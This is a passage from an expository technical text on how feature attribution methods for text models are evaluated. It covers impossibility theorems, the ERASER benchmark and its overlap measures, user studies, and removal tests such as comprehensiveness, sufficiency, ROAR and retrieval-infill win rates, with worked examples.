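Every complete method has to give the feature a score of 1 in all three cases. A developer therefore can't tell from the score whether increasing the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

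In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues turned this kind of example into a general result. They assume that the method is complete and linear, in a weaker sense than the axiom above: if a model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score is what it would get from its own function alone. They also assume that the feature varies continuously, that the baseline can take values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it, as ReLU networks can.

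Suppose a developer uses the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Let s be the chance of recognising a rising model and t the chance of recognising a falling one, each for the least favourable model of its kind. By the theorem, s + t can't exceed 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing. The same limit applies to deciding whether the feature matters locally. The plain gradient, which is not complete, gives the correct answer to that question for small enough changes.

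The theorem doesn't directly cover words that are only present or absent, because such a feature has no values close to the input. But the score of 0 for "bad" in the toy model is ambiguous in a similar way. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value also give scores of 1 and 0 for the function g = a, which ignores "bad", although deleting "bad" changes the toy model's output and not g's. Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021) overlooked this ambiguity when they took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry criterion for a clinical trial hadn't affected the measured benefit. Bilodeau and colleagues use their study as a warning.

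### How far the impossibility result reaches

The guarantee fails for the worst model in a large class, and training may never produce such a model. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that structure in the data or the learning algorithm could make attributions more useful in practice. They tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. In nearly all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at predicting the direction of a feature's effect and detecting whether the feature mattered. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. The objection that the result covers only the worst case is therefore weak for those models, but it remains open for language models because none of the experiments used text.

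A developer can also avoid the theorem by querying the model about the exact question. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for detecting whether changing a feature by up to δ can raise the output by at least ε. If the output never changes faster than L times the feature, n random queries succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five queries give 92%. Getting above 90% for ten features that vary together takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. One query is enough to find out whether deleting a single word from a text changes the label.

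*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test for explanations. An explanation is informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be, given its prediction on one input. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative when the model could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative if the function is known to have small slopes and little curvature, and SHAP does if the trees are known to be shallow. An explanation can also become informative if its provider certifies that it holds throughout a region around the input.

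They conclude that without such assurances, current explanations of single predictions are meaningless. That seems too strong for debugging, since a gradient still correctly describes the effect of a tiny change to a given input. Their argument is more convincing for regulators, who need to know how a system treats other inputs. The analysis is set up for tabular data, and its condition is hard to meet for a language model, because the developer would have to show that the output changes slowly between nearby texts.

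When two words carry the same information, two equally accurate classifiers may rely on different ones, such as "superb" in one and "moving" in the other. A faithful ranking of the words must then change from one classifier to the other, so it can't also be stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a general proof of this conflict for correlated features, although its worked cases are tree ensembles and linear regression.

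### Why methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues (2022) found that methods often disagree in practice, which they called the disagreement problem, and that practitioners rely on personal preference to choose between them. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) explains much of this disagreement by showing that eight common methods all fit a linear model to the original one. The methods differ in the altered inputs they use and in how they measure the error of the fit. The plain gradient uses tiny shifts of the input, integrated gradients use copies scaled down towards zero, and LIME and KernelSHAP use copies with random sets of features removed.

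On this account, the conflicting scores for "not bad" are all correct. Scores of 3 and 2 describe the text with at most one word missing, and scores of 1 and 0 come from a fit to all four versions. No single set of scores can serve both purposes. Even with a constant added, one score per word must miss the output for at least one of the four versions by 1 or more, because the words contribute an extra 4 when they appear together, and a sum of separate word scores can't reproduce that. Han and colleagues prove a general "no free lunch" result: an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood always fits badly in another, unless the model is as simple as the explanation.

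The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of the methods. Han and colleagues tested methods on a network that predicted life expectancy by altering the features that each method ranked least important. If a method ranks features well, these alterations should change the prediction little. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, leave-one-out and integrated gradients did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it did best. A comparison that alters features in only one of these ways can therefore favour methods whose own altered inputs resemble those of the test.

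The framework of Han and colleagues is limited for text because none of its eight methods replaces a feature with arbitrary other values, as happens when one word is swapped for another. They recommend designing new methods for such inputs. The framework also does not cover some methods that pass scores back through the layers, such as DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP. Attributions can also disagree for reasons other than neighbourhoods, such as two analysts choosing different target scores or baselines.

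### Choosing a method with the help of a proof

A proof helps most when it guarantees a property the user needs. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that estimates insurance premiums, where the number itself matters. An insurer who wants to divide the premium among a customer's characteristics needs completeness. An auditor checking whether a classifier used an applicant's name needs unused features to score 0, which rules out Shapley values based on matching training examples. A developer who plans to delete a word does not need completeness and can use leave-one-out, because its score is exactly the effect of the deletion.

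An attribution method can produce useful or useless rankings whether or not it satisfies a given axiom. Nguyen used integrated gradients on OLMoE, where switching between experts makes the method incomplete, meaning that its scores don't sum to the target. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues therefore doesn't apply. The method's rankings still beat random ones for 91% of generated tokens when he removed the top-scored features, and for 78% when he restored them. The size of the completeness error correlated only weakly with these results (−0.26 and −0.22). This evidence comes from one method on short answers, but it suggests that developers shouldn't reject a ranking just because its scores are incomplete.

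## Evidence from people: marked passages and user studies

Checking whether an attribution picked out the right words in a particular review requires evidence beyond axioms. A developer can ask people which words justify the label and compare their choices with the scores, which measures plausibility. A developer can also show people the attributions and measure whether they get better at a task, such as predicting the model's answers. Sun calls that kind of benefit utility.

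### The ERASER benchmark

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) converted seven existing English datasets into one format. Each example has a text, a correct label and a human rationale, meaning the passages annotators marked as evidence for that label.

| Dataset | Question for the model | Training / test examples | Average tokens | Share of text marked | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
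| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not affect an outcome in a clinical trial? | 7,958 / 959 | 4,761 | 1.3% | not measured |
| BoolQ | Is the answer to a question about a Wikipedia text yes or no? | 6,363 / 2,817 | 3,583 | 6.6% | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 1,600 / 200 | 774 | 9.4% | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Does a source text support or refute a claim? | 97,957 / 6,111 | 327 | 20.0% | 0.85 |
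| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer to a question about a passage true? | 24,029 / 4,848 | 303 | 17.4% | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers to a common-sense question is right? | 8,733 / 1,092 | 28 | 26.6% | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence imply, contradict or leave open another? | 549,309 / 9,807 | 16 | 27.3% | 0.74 |

Most of the marks come from the original datasets, whose creators collected them under different rules. The average marked passage is 1.8 tokens long in e-SNLI, 7.7 in Movie Reviews and 110 in BoolQ.

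The passages people mark to justify a label may not include all the evidence for it. DeYoung and colleagues therefore hired people to mark everything relevant in parts of three datasets. Two fluent English speakers marked 200 film reviews, spending about five minutes on each. Four medical professionals marked 125 trial reports, spending an average of 31 minutes on each. For BoolQ, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk marked each of 199 documents. They earned $1.50 for an average of 21 minutes' work, or about $4.30 an hour, a rate DeYoung and colleagues had not intended.

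In the validation sets, the exhaustive marks cover 19% of the text in film reviews, compared with 7% for the original marks, and 4.5% in trial reports, compared with 1.4%. The exhaustive figures come from fewer documents. A method scored against the original marks loses precision whenever it highlights evidence that the annotator left unmarked.

The last column of the table gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

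κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of words on which two sets of marks agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical marks.

The agreement figures are only loosely comparable across datasets. The 0.85 for FEVER comes from 24 documents, while the 0.74 for e-SNLI comes from 9,807. For some datasets, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks, which inflates agreement. Evidence Inference has no agreement figure because only one professional marked each trial report.

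### Measuring overlap

In the review "A slow start, but the acting is superb," an annotator marks "the acting is superb" as the evidence for a positive label. One attribution method ranks the eight words, from highest to lowest, as "superb", "slow", "acting", "but", "start", "is", "the", "a". Its selection is the top four words, to match the number the annotator marked. Another method selects the phrase "acting is superb".

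Intersection over union (IOU) is the number of words two stretches of text share, divided by the number they cover together. "Acting is superb" shares three words with the marked phrase, and together they cover four, so the IOU is 3/4. ERASER counts a selected stretch as a match if its IOU with a marked stretch is above 0.5, then computes an F1 score from the matches.

Token F1 compares the method's selection with the annotator's marks word by word. Precision P is the share of selected words that the annotator marked, recall R is the share of marked words that the method selected, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

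| Selection | Best IOU | IOU F1 | Token F1 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "slow", "but", "acting", "superb" | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "acting is superb" | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The scattered selection includes the two most informative words, but its IOU F1 is 0 because no single word covers more than half of the marked phrase. IOU F1 therefore favours methods that select whole phrases. The selection's token F1 is 0.50, but two random sets of four words would score the same on average, so κ is 0. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, prefer κ partly because it corrects for chance agreement.

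The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) uses the whole ranking, so it needs no cut-off. A common way to compute it is to take the precision each time the ranking reaches a marked word and average the results. In the first method's ranking, the marked words are in positions 1, 3, 6 and 7, which gives

(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6 + 4/7) / 4 = 0.68

A perfect ranking scores 1.

### Attention agreed with people most often

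DeYoung and colleagues computed AUPRC for three attribution methods and a random ranking. On each dataset, they applied all the methods to the same model. For the five datasets with shorter texts, the model was BERT with an LSTM on top. They could not run BERT on the two with the longest texts, so they replaced it with GloVe, a pretrained table of word vectors.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
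|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

Attention scored highest on five of the seven datasets, though on CoS-E it barely beat the random ranking. The random ranking's AUPRC varies from 0.014 to 0.594 across datasets, so a score of 0.5 is excellent on Evidence Inference but worse than chance on CoS-E. Averaging AUPRC over the datasets would hide these differences.

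An attribution can overlap heavily with the passages people marked even when the model did not use those passages to work out its answers. On BoolQ, attention picked out the marked passages far better than chance, yet the model's F1 score on the questions was 0.47, roughly what tossing a coin would give. LIME's highlights matched people's less often than attention's did, but LIME did better on most datasets when DeYoung and colleagues measured the effect of removing the highlighted words.

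They also tried models that first select some of the text and then predict the label from the selection alone. A pair of BERT models of this kind reached a token F1 of 0.81 on FEVER but only 0.13 on BoolQ. On e-SNLI, the pair agreed with annotators slightly better than another design did (0.701 against 0.692), but it was much worse at predicting the label (0.73 against 0.92).

### Comparing two models by their overlap

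Researchers can run ERASER's texts through any model that outputs scores and compute the same measures for each model. If they apply several attribution methods to one model, as in the table above, a difference in overlap comes from the methods. The cause of a difference is harder to identify when they use a single method to compare models.

Suppose annotators marked "superb", and one sentiment classifier relies on that word while another relies on the rating "9 / 10". A faithful attribution method will have high overlap with the annotation on the first classifier and low overlap on the second, although it explains both equally well. The difference reflects the models' reasoning, so it may interest a developer who wants a model to use the same evidence as people. But the developer can interpret it this way only if they already trust the attribution method.

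The marks support the correct label, so a faithful attribution for a wrong prediction gets no credit. Brandl and Eberle avoid this problem by asking a model for its important words only when its answer is right. Each model's explanations then cover a different set of texts, which matters when comparing models whose accuracy differs. On one of their tasks, finding a particular sign of forced labour in news articles, the F1 scores of four models ran from 0.25 to 0.57, so the weakest model's explanations may have covered mainly the easy articles.

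Brandl and Eberle also applied LRP and input times gradient to these models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral). Both methods tended to highlight structural and formatting tokens, much as integrated gradients did in Nguyen's experiments on OLMoE. Annotators don't mark such tokens, so if an analyst leaves them in the ranking, overlap will be low even for a model that relied on the right evidence. Chat templates also differ between models, so two models can differ in overlap simply because one template contains more formatting.

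### The annotators' instructions

The rules for marking can also determine which method scores best. In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark words in both sentences if the sentences contradicted each other, but could mark words only in the second if the first neither implied nor contradicted it. In the latter case, any credit an attribution gives to the first sentence counts as an error, even though a model has to read both sentences to tell how they are related. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) also criticises the instructions for leading annotators to leave words common to both sentences unmarked. In "A man is asleep" and "A man is running", the contradiction depends on "man" referring to the same person, but the human rationale would probably contain only "asleep" and "running".

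When several people mark a text, researchers have to combine their choices. Suppose three annotators mark "superb", "acting is superb" and "the acting is superb". An attribution that selects only "superb" has a recall of 0.25 against the union of their choices and 1 against the intersection. Papers differ in which they use, even for the same data. For the roughly 19,000 posts in HateXplain, *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) uses the union, while *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) uses both the union and the intersection.

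Some human rationales were originally labels for a different task. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* builds one set from sentences in which annotators had labelled the arguments. It uses those labels as the rationale for a new task, deciding whether a sentence contains an argument. The labels are probably sensible rationales, but the annotators did not choose them to explain that decision.

### Public test sets and newer data

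DeYoung and colleagues published ERASER's test sets, partly because they considered the choice of measures unsettled, and planned to add hidden test data later. Language models trained on web text since that publication may have had the test texts, labels and marks in their training data.

Brandl and Eberle assume that most current models have seen the English version of SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews, but they did not test this. Their models' scores are only indirect evidence. All four models scored 0.98 or 0.99 on SST, but only 0.24 to 0.45 on a set of climate claims with four possible verdicts. Exposure to SST could explain part of that gap, but the climate task is also much harder. The models scored 0.84 to 1.00 on Danish and Italian translations of SST sentences, so they don't seem to depend on having memorised the English wording.

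Exposure could lower or raise overlap. If a model has memorised a label, it can answer without using the marked evidence, which would lower the overlap of a faithful attribution. It could also have memorised the marks and repeat them when a user asks for its important words, which would raise the overlap of its self-explanation. Gradient and removal methods don't rely on a list written by the model, so they are less open to such copying. Researchers could measure the effect of exposure by collecting marks on newly written texts of the same kind and comparing the overlap on old and new texts.

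Brandl and Eberle collected new marks for 104 climate claims, each with five pieces of evidence from Wikipedia. Their three annotators reached an average κ of only 0.36. One claim, that the polar bear population has been growing, doesn't specify a place or period, so people could reasonably disagree about which evidence is relevant. An attribution with a κ of 0.36 on these texts would agree with the annotators as well as they agreed with one another, but the same κ on FEVER would be poor.

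Much of the newer data outside English concerns hate speech. *X-MuTeST* (2026) provides word-level marks in Hindi, Telugu and English. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* uses BullySent, a dataset of about 6,400 posts that mix Hindi and English and have many inconsistent spellings. *MFTCXplain* (2025) lists other datasets in Vietnamese, Brazilian Portuguese, Persian, and mixtures of English with Tamil or Kannada.

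Translating existing examples is a cheaper option. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) uses machine translation to produce Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali versions of test examples from e-SNLI, FEVER and HateXplain. Each language then has the same content and labels, but word-level marks are harder to transfer because a translation can split, merge or reorder the marked words. Having annotators mark the translated text, as Danish and Italian speakers did for SST, avoids this problem.

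### Predicting what a model will do

A person who understands a model should be able to predict its outputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people make these predictions. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions over 39 test sessions. One model classified sentences from film reviews, and another used tabular data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

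The experiment had two versions. In one, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new ones. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the other, students saw an input, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Half of the model's predictions were wrong, so students could not succeed by guessing the correct label.

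LIME raised students' accuracy on the tabular data by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20. On text, it raised accuracy by 1 point, with an interval of about −9 to 11. None of the other four explanation methods had a clear effect on text either. The intervals on text are wide enough to include a useful benefit, so the study doesn't establish that LIME is useless for text. However, students answered the same questions twice, and practice alone could have improved their second attempt, so the small gain on text is even weaker evidence that LIME helps.

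In one example from the study, LIME's weights gave readers no reason to expect that an edit would change the prediction. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but switched to negative when "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were replaced with other words. LIME had listed all three words, but with weights below 0.04, compared with 0.91 for the constant term in its linear model. After students had seen explanations from the various methods, only 7 of their 13 answers about this sentence were correct.

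Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME got the highest average rating on text, 4.8 out of 7, despite its negligible effect. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that the students' predictions were more accurate when their ratings were higher. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. Asking people whether an attribution is helpful may measure little more than whether they like it.

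### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

Debugging is harder than prediction because the developer doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied debugging with image models in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a signal, such as a text tag, to the training images of one class so that the model learnt to associate it with that class. To test a model, they added the signal to clean images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if this changed more than 85% of its predictions to the class with the signal, and as sound if it changed fewer than 10%.

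They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants were warned about possible false signals and others were not. The attribution method was SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Other participants saw how much the model relied on named concepts, or which training images had influenced it most, or only its predictions. These are the median ratings:

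| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

SmoothGrad made people more cautious about the faulty model than predictions alone did, but they didn't reject it. Their median rating was 3, and the warning didn't lower it. Only participants who received both the warning and the named concepts rejected the faulty model.

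Attributions can also raise false alarms by highlighting a feature that the model ignores, which could easily lead a developer to reject a good model. Adebayo and colleagues took X-rays that carried a hospital tag and compared their attribution maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. When the task was estimating bone age, the similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for faulty models, depending on the method, but still 0.46 to 0.61 for sound models that ignored the tag.

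They advise developers to form a specific suspicion first, then compute attributions for inputs that contain the suspected signal and for the class it would favour. For example, a developer who inspects only reviews without ratings will never see "9 / 10" highlighted, however faithful the method. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic about detecting unknown signals. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and argues that some may be effective.

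### Studies with language models

Recent studies of attributions for language models tend to collect opinions or to use another model in place of people. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets users group words into larger features before computing attributions. Ten participants used it to create explanations, and people later rated these human-made explanations the most helpful in 64% of comparisons. This result is encouraging for letting users choose the features, but Hase and Bansal's results give reason to doubt that ratings reflect how much an explanation actually helps.

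The wording of the questions matters too. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) showed each participant six attributions, three for generated code and three for code summaries. To assess faithfulness, it asked whether the highest-scored features matched the participant's own judgement of importance, but a match would establish only plausibility.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, returned to prediction, with GPT-5-mini in the role of the person. They took 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered the questions, and MExGen scored the parts of the input for one answer in each pair. GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's answer to the other question, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table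 gives the change in the percentage of exactly correct predictions:

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest-scored word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| highest-scored sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| the model's reasoning before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Single words had almost no effect, which fits the weak results for LIME on text. Sentences did much better, so the choice of feature can affect usefulness more than small differences between attribution methods do.

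It's less clear that these explanations helped GPT-5-mini understand the particular model. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, accuracy still rose by 18 points on average. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, and highlighted sentences may work the same way. The gains from highlighted sentences also did not carry over when Hong and Roth trained a smaller model to imitate the original one using its explanations.

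Hong and Roth acknowledge that it is still unknown how closely GPT-5-mini's predictions resemble people's. They recruited 28 volunteers for an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), but those volunteers worked with explanations the model had written itself, and most of them already used language models frequently. A comparable experiment with attributions would need to show people sentences highlighted for one model, ask them to predict that model's answers, and give a control group sentences highlighted for a different model.

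## Tests that remove or replace parts of the input

Removal tests give more direct evidence than human rationales or user studies of whether a model relied on the words that an attribution ranks highest. The tester changes the text, runs the model again and measures the effect. If a classifier labeled a review positive because of the word "superb", removing that word should make it less confident. These tests need no annotators, so researchers can run them on any dataset and on any model that returns probabilities.

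### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted label on the full text x, and let r be the words with the highest attribution scores. In ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues define the two standard measures as

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives "A slow start, but the acting is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an attribution ranks "acting" and "superb" highest. The probability is 0.40 without these two words and 0.85 with only these two. Comprehensiveness is the drop from removing the words, 0.50 (higher is better), and sufficiency is the drop from keeping only them, 0.05 (lower is better).

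The two measures can disagree when several words carry the same information. If either "superb" or "moving" is enough for a positive prediction and the attribution highlights only "superb", sufficiency is 0, a perfect score. Comprehensiveness is also 0, but that is the score a word with no influence would get.

The tester also has to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to use the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. The other is to average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens:

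average comprehensiveness = (1/6) Σ_k [ p(x) − p(x without r_k) ], for k = 0 to 5

The sum has six terms because it includes the unaltered text, where the fall is 0. If the other five falls are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.55, the average is 0.20. In a 16-token text, the three smallest cut-offs are 0.2, 0.8 and 1.6 tokens, so the result for short texts depends partly on rounding.

These averages mean little without a comparison, so DeYoung and colleagues also computed them for random scores. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. On e-SNLI, attention had a sufficiency of 0.583, compared with 0.487 for random scores, so keeping the words with the most attention preserved the prediction less well than keeping random words.

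LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores on six of the seven datasets. Both LIME and this test delete words, so LIME had the advantage that Han and colleagues identified for methods that alter the input in the same way as the test.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve extends comprehensiveness to the whole ranking. The tester removes features one at a time, from highest-scored to lowest, until nothing is left, and plots the probability of the original output after each step. Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE this way, overwriting each sentence with end-of-sequence tokens. The summary score is the area under the curve, and a smaller area is better because it means the probability fell sooner.

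Here are two rankings of the same four sentences:

| Sentences removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Ranking B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

For an insertion curve, the tester instead starts from an empty or fully masked text and restores the features in order of their scores, so a larger area under the curve is better. Both curves include many points where most of the text is missing, and these count as much towards the area as points where the text is nearly complete.

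### One name for several measures

Researchers use the same names for different calculations. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. Sun ignores probabilities and counts how often the predicted label changes when the top words are missing, and how often it stays the same when only those words remain. For the review above, the three definitions give:

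| Definition | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Better sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.05 | lower |
| Hsia and colleagues | 0.50 | −0.05 | higher |
| Sun | 1 | 1 | higher |

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) uses ERASER's formulas for sufficiency and comprehensiveness but swaps their descriptions in the prose, describing sufficiency as the effect of removing the top words and comprehensiveness as the effect of removing everything else. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several "inequivalent" measures of faithfulness, one of which checks only whether the scores sum to the change from the baseline. Integrated gradients pass that check by construction, even when their ranking is poor. Readers therefore can't compare a sufficiency of 0.05 in one paper with 0.60 in another until they have checked both papers' formulas, cut-offs,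 and operators (the rules for removing words).

### Text unlike anything in training

Removing "acting" and "superb" from the example leaves "A slow start, but the is". Few classifiers have been trained on text like this, so the output may have fallen from 0.90 to 0.40 because the classifier relied on those two words, or because the broken sentence disrupted it in a way that has little to do with them. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) raised this objection to removal tests in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, and most later work on the tests responds to it.

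A classifier can also stay confident when parts of the text are removed. Hsia and colleagues split film reviews into the highest-scored tenth of the tokens and the rest. Their BERT classifier's average confidence was 85.8% on the top tenth alone and 77.7% on the rest. Some of this is expected, because long reviews contain evidence in many places. But a tenth of a review is a very odd text, and high confidence on it doesn't show that the classifier processes it the same way as the full review.

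The objection is especially serious when comparing models. Suppose one classifier was trained on carefully edited reviews and another on social-media posts full of fragments. Deleting words may disrupt the first more than the second, which would give the first a higher comprehensiveness score even if the attributions were equally faithful for both.

### Retraining and fine-tuning

Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in 2019. They removed the highest-ranked features from every training and test example, trained a new model on the altered data and measured its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on inputs with gaps, a fall in accuracy should mean that the missing features were informative.

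Redundant words also cause trouble when the model is retrained. If the tester removes "superb" from all the reviews, the new model can learn to use "moving" instead, and its accuracy may not fall. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) introduces Recursive ROAR, which masks some of the words, retrains the model and computes new attributions for the retrained model. It then uses those attributions to choose the next words to mask. If the retrained model has switched to "moving", the next round can mask that word as well. The attribution method counts as faithful if accuracy is lower than when the same number of random words are masked.

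Recursive ROAR is practical for small models such as an LSTM or RoBERTa, but it needs new attributions for the whole dataset and a new training run at every step. Ten steps with five random seeds require 50 runs for one method on one dataset. Its inventors considered it infeasible for SHAP and difficult even for T5, which is much smaller than today's largest models.

Hsia and colleagues raise a more basic problem. ROAR retrains the model, so the model it tests is different from the one being explained. ROAR measures whether an attribution method finds words that are informative about the label, but it can't establish that the original model used those words, since the retrained model may have learnt to rely on others.

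*F-Fidelity* (2024) makes a smaller change. It fine-tunes the existing model on altered inputs and then runs the removal test on the fine-tuned model. The paper checks this test by adding increasing amounts of random noise to an attribution method's scores, so the correct order of the results was known in advance. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier measures did on images, time series and text. This shows that the test can detect noise in one method's scores, which is easier than ranking two methods that both make systematic errors. F-Fidelity also needs the model's weights and a separate round of fine-tuning for each dataset.

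A developer can avoid this mismatch by deploying a model already trained to handle missing words, as *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes such training part of its definition of faithfulness.

### Comparing the highlighted words with random ones

It's also possible to leave the model alone and change the test. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare the highlighted words with random sets of the same size, on the reasoning that any damage from removing words affects both. They first compute how much of the prediction the highlighted words r retain:

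retention = [ s(r) − s(∅) ] / [ s(x) − s(∅) ]

Here s is the score of the predicted label and ∅ is the empty text. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78. It gives 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, and 0.50 for an empty text. The two words therefore retain (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the full text's gain in score over the empty text.

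Basu and Chakraborty then repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of words. The win rate is the share of these sets that retain less than the highlighted words do. If 46 of the 50 retain less, the win rate is 92%. Random highlighting should score about 50%. Even a 92% win rate on one text is weak evidence, with a p-value of about 0.10, so they use 500 texts per dataset.

They use two operators. Deletion keeps only the highlighted words. Retrieval infill keeps those words and replaces the others with passages from other texts in the same dataset, after filtering out words that name a label. The model then receives a text of normal length made of ordinary phrases. In the example, when words such as "slow" and "familiar" fill the gaps, the win rate of "gorgeous" and "seductive" falls from 92% to 44%, which would change the verdict from faithful to slightly worse than chance.

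### When the operator changes the verdict

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient attributions on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Besides e-SNLI and IMDB, they used SST-2, the two-label version of SST, and AG News, where the model assigns news items to one of four topics. They always treated the top 20% of tokens as highlighted. The table gives the win rates of attention in percent, first with deletion and then with infill:

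| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
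| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

The results change most for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. Attention looks highly faithful with deletion, scoring 86.4%, but scores 42.6% with infill, which is worse than random words. Llama 3.2 would rank above Qwen on this dataset if only deletion were used, and last of the seven if only infill were used.

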